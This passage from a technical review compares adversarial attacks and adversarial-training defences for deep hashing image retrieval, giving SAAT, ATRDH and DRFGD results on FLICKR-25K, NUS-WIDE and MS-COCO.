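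However, no attack is always the strongest. One ATRDH model, which combined the hashing method CSQ with a VGG19 network, scored 29.4% under SAAT's attack and 19.3% under SDHA. A careful tester would run several attacks and report the lowest score.

SAAT's code also improves targeted attacks. The attacker computes the code for the target label and alters the image to move its code towards the target's code. With 32-bit codes, this gave a t-MAP of 88.9% on FLICKR-25K, 74.0% on NUS-WIDE and 58.0% on MS-COCO, which was 3 to 5 points above DHTA on each. Only ProS-GAN did better in any test, by less than 2 points on NUS-WIDE with 16-bit and 32-bit codes.

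SAAT's attack needs about 100 steps, compared with 2,000 for DHTA. In an untargeted test on NUS-WIDE, the score fell from 77.5% to 13.5% after 10 steps and 12.0% after 100, and another 900 steps lowered it by only 0.1 points more. The SAAT paper attributes this speed to the code, but the 20-step comparison suggests that most of it comes from the optimiser. With that optimiser, DHTA lost less than 2 points on each of the three collections when cut from 2,000 steps to 20.

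### One round of training

SAAT starts with a trained hashing model and goes through the training images 20 more times. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It computes each image's code b from the labels and hash codes of the training images.
2. It attacks each image for seven steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 8 levels, to raise the loss −(1/K) b·tanh(f(x′)).
3. It updates the model to lower the same loss, which moves the attacked image's code back towards b.

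The update also includes the hashing method's original loss on the unaltered images, so that ordinary searches keep working, and a small term that pushes the attacked image's outputs towards +1 or −1.

Suppose b is ++−− and the model's smoothed outputs for a cat photograph are 0.9, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.7. The loss is −0.8, close to its minimum of −1. The attack changes the outputs to 0.9, −0.5, −0.8 and 0.4, which flips the second and fourth bits and raises the loss to −0.2. The update then adjusts the model so that its outputs for the attacked photograph move back toward ++−−.

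In ordinary adversarial training, the attack moves an image away from its label, and the model learns to restore that label. Here b is used for both purposes. ATRDH instead attacks towards another class's trained prototype and trains the model to return the attacked image's code to that of the original image, so for an unusual cat image, the model learns to restore an unusual code.

CgAT introduced this use of a computed code for both attack and defence. Wang and colleagues report that its scores under attack were higher than ATRDH's by an average of 18.6 points on FLICKR-25K, 12.4 on NUS-WIDE and 11.6 on MS-COCO.

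### What the models keep, and what they lose

The next table shows the results for SAAT, averaged over four code lengths. Each cell gives the search score for ordinary queries, then the score under SAAT's own untargeted attack.

| Training | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.0 / 14.7 | 77.5 / 11.9 | 56.8 / 10.8 |
| ATRDH | 72.0 / 32.9 | 66.1 / 38.7 | 50.6 / 23.3 |
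| SAAT | 72.8 / 39.6 | 60.8 / 50.3 | 49.6 / 32.0 |

Under attack, SAAT models scored 7 to 12 points higher than ATRDH models. But the attack still removed almost half of the SAAT model's accuracy on FLICKR-25K, and SAAT models scored 7 to 17 points lower than undefended models on ordinary queries. The SAAT paper calls this a slight decrease, which is hard to accept for the 17-point loss on NUS-WIDE. SAAT scored 12 points higher than ATRDH there under attack, but 5 points lower on ordinary queries.

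In a further test on NUS-WIDE, SAAT beat ATRDH in all 12 combinations of three other hashing methods and four networks, both on ordinary queries and under attack. Its lead under attack ranged from 4 to 17 points.

Another experiment suggests that the code alone doesn't determine how robust the model becomes. Wang and colleagues trained models on NUS-WIDE with pharos codes and nearly the same loss as SAAT, then attacked them with PgA.

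| Code length | Ordinary queries | Under PgA | ATRDH model under PgA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 70.5 | 26.7 | 37.5 |
| 32 bits | 68.5 | 37.7 | 42.2 |
| 64 bits | 62.3 | 49.7 | 39.5 |

These models were weaker than ATRDH's at 16 and 32 bits and stronger only at 64. Models that kept more accuracy on ordinary queries kept less under attack, and the 64-bit model came close to SAAT's results on both. The models may therefore represent different compromises between the two goals. The SAAT paper reports the same trade-off. Raising the weight of the loss on attacked images to 1 made the model more robust but less accurate on ordinary queries.

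### Do the defences work against other targets?

PgA's results show that ATRDH, which trains against targeted attacks, gives much less protection when the attack moves away from a well-chosen code. Protection carries over better from untargeted to targeted attacks. SAAT trains only against its own untargeted attack, but it also makes targeted attacks less effective. The figures below are t-MAP for 32-bit models, first without a defence and then with SAAT.

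| Targeted attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exemplar | 81.8 / 71.1 | 69.2 / 37.7 | 52.7 / 33.1 |
| DHTA | 83.5 / 72.3 | 70.9 / 38.2 | 53.4 / 33.3 |
| THA | 87.8 / 74.4 | 73.0 / 38.7 | 52.9 / 34.4 |
| SAAT's code | 88.9 / 76.5 | 74.0 / 39.4 | 58.0 / 36.3 |

On the defended NUS-WIDE model, the best and worst targets were less than 2 points apart, compared with 5 on the undefended one. The model probably stopped all four attacks too far from their targets for the choice of target to matter much. On FLICKR-25K, the defence was much less effective, and even the single exemplar reached 71%.

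The most useful recent test is in *DRFGD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares the defences SAAT and ATRDH on systems that search between images and text. It uses two attacks that neither defence had trained on: EQB2A, an untargeted attack that learns from the attacked system's outputs, and TA-DCH, a targeted attack with a learned code. The table gives averages over three hashing models and three collections for altered images used to search for text.

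| Defence | Ordinary queries, own class | Under EQB2A, own class | Under TA-DCH, attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.6 | 76.0 |
| ATRDH | 72.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| SAAT | 73.5 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
| DRFGD | 76.8 | 65.6 | 59.5 |

In the last column, lower is better for the defender. Both older defences helped against both attacks, but SAAT no longer had a clear lead over ATRDH. Yu and colleagues suggest that SAAT relies on fixed class representatives, which may be of limited use against unfamiliar attacks. They did not test this explanation separately. They did not include an attack like PgA, so all of these defences may be weaker than they look.

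DRFGD leaves the search model unchanged. It separates features that stay stable under attack from those that don't, and uses the stable ones to rebuild the input before the search. Its training attack gives the most weight to whichever relevant items are closest to the attacked input, rather than replacing them all with one code. With 32-bit codes, an item whose code is one bit closer than another's counts almost twice as much. This is a soft version of nearest-member distance, which suits an attack that has to get away from every member of a class. DRFGD's experiments don't compare this objective with a class code, so its contribution to the better results is unknown. *FPAD* (2025), which addresses the same kind of search, still uses class prototypes to guide the attacks it trains on.

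The newest targeted attacks on image hashing have not been tested against these defences. Liu and colleagues tested DiffHash only on undefended models. Huang and Shen tested HUANG against JPEG compression, reduced image detail and added random noise, which lowered its t-MAP only slightly. They did not test it against adversarially trained models.

A guarantee that covers every possible attack would avoid the problem of choosing a target. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests for such a guarantee in perceptual hashes, which identify near-copies of known images. Its defence, DualShield, requires no retraining. The evaluation runs attacks adapted to the defence and measures a certified radius, a size of change below which no alteration of the query can defeat the match, whatever the attack's target. It also counts false matches between unrelated images, because a system could otherwise seem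 robust by accepting almost anything as a match.
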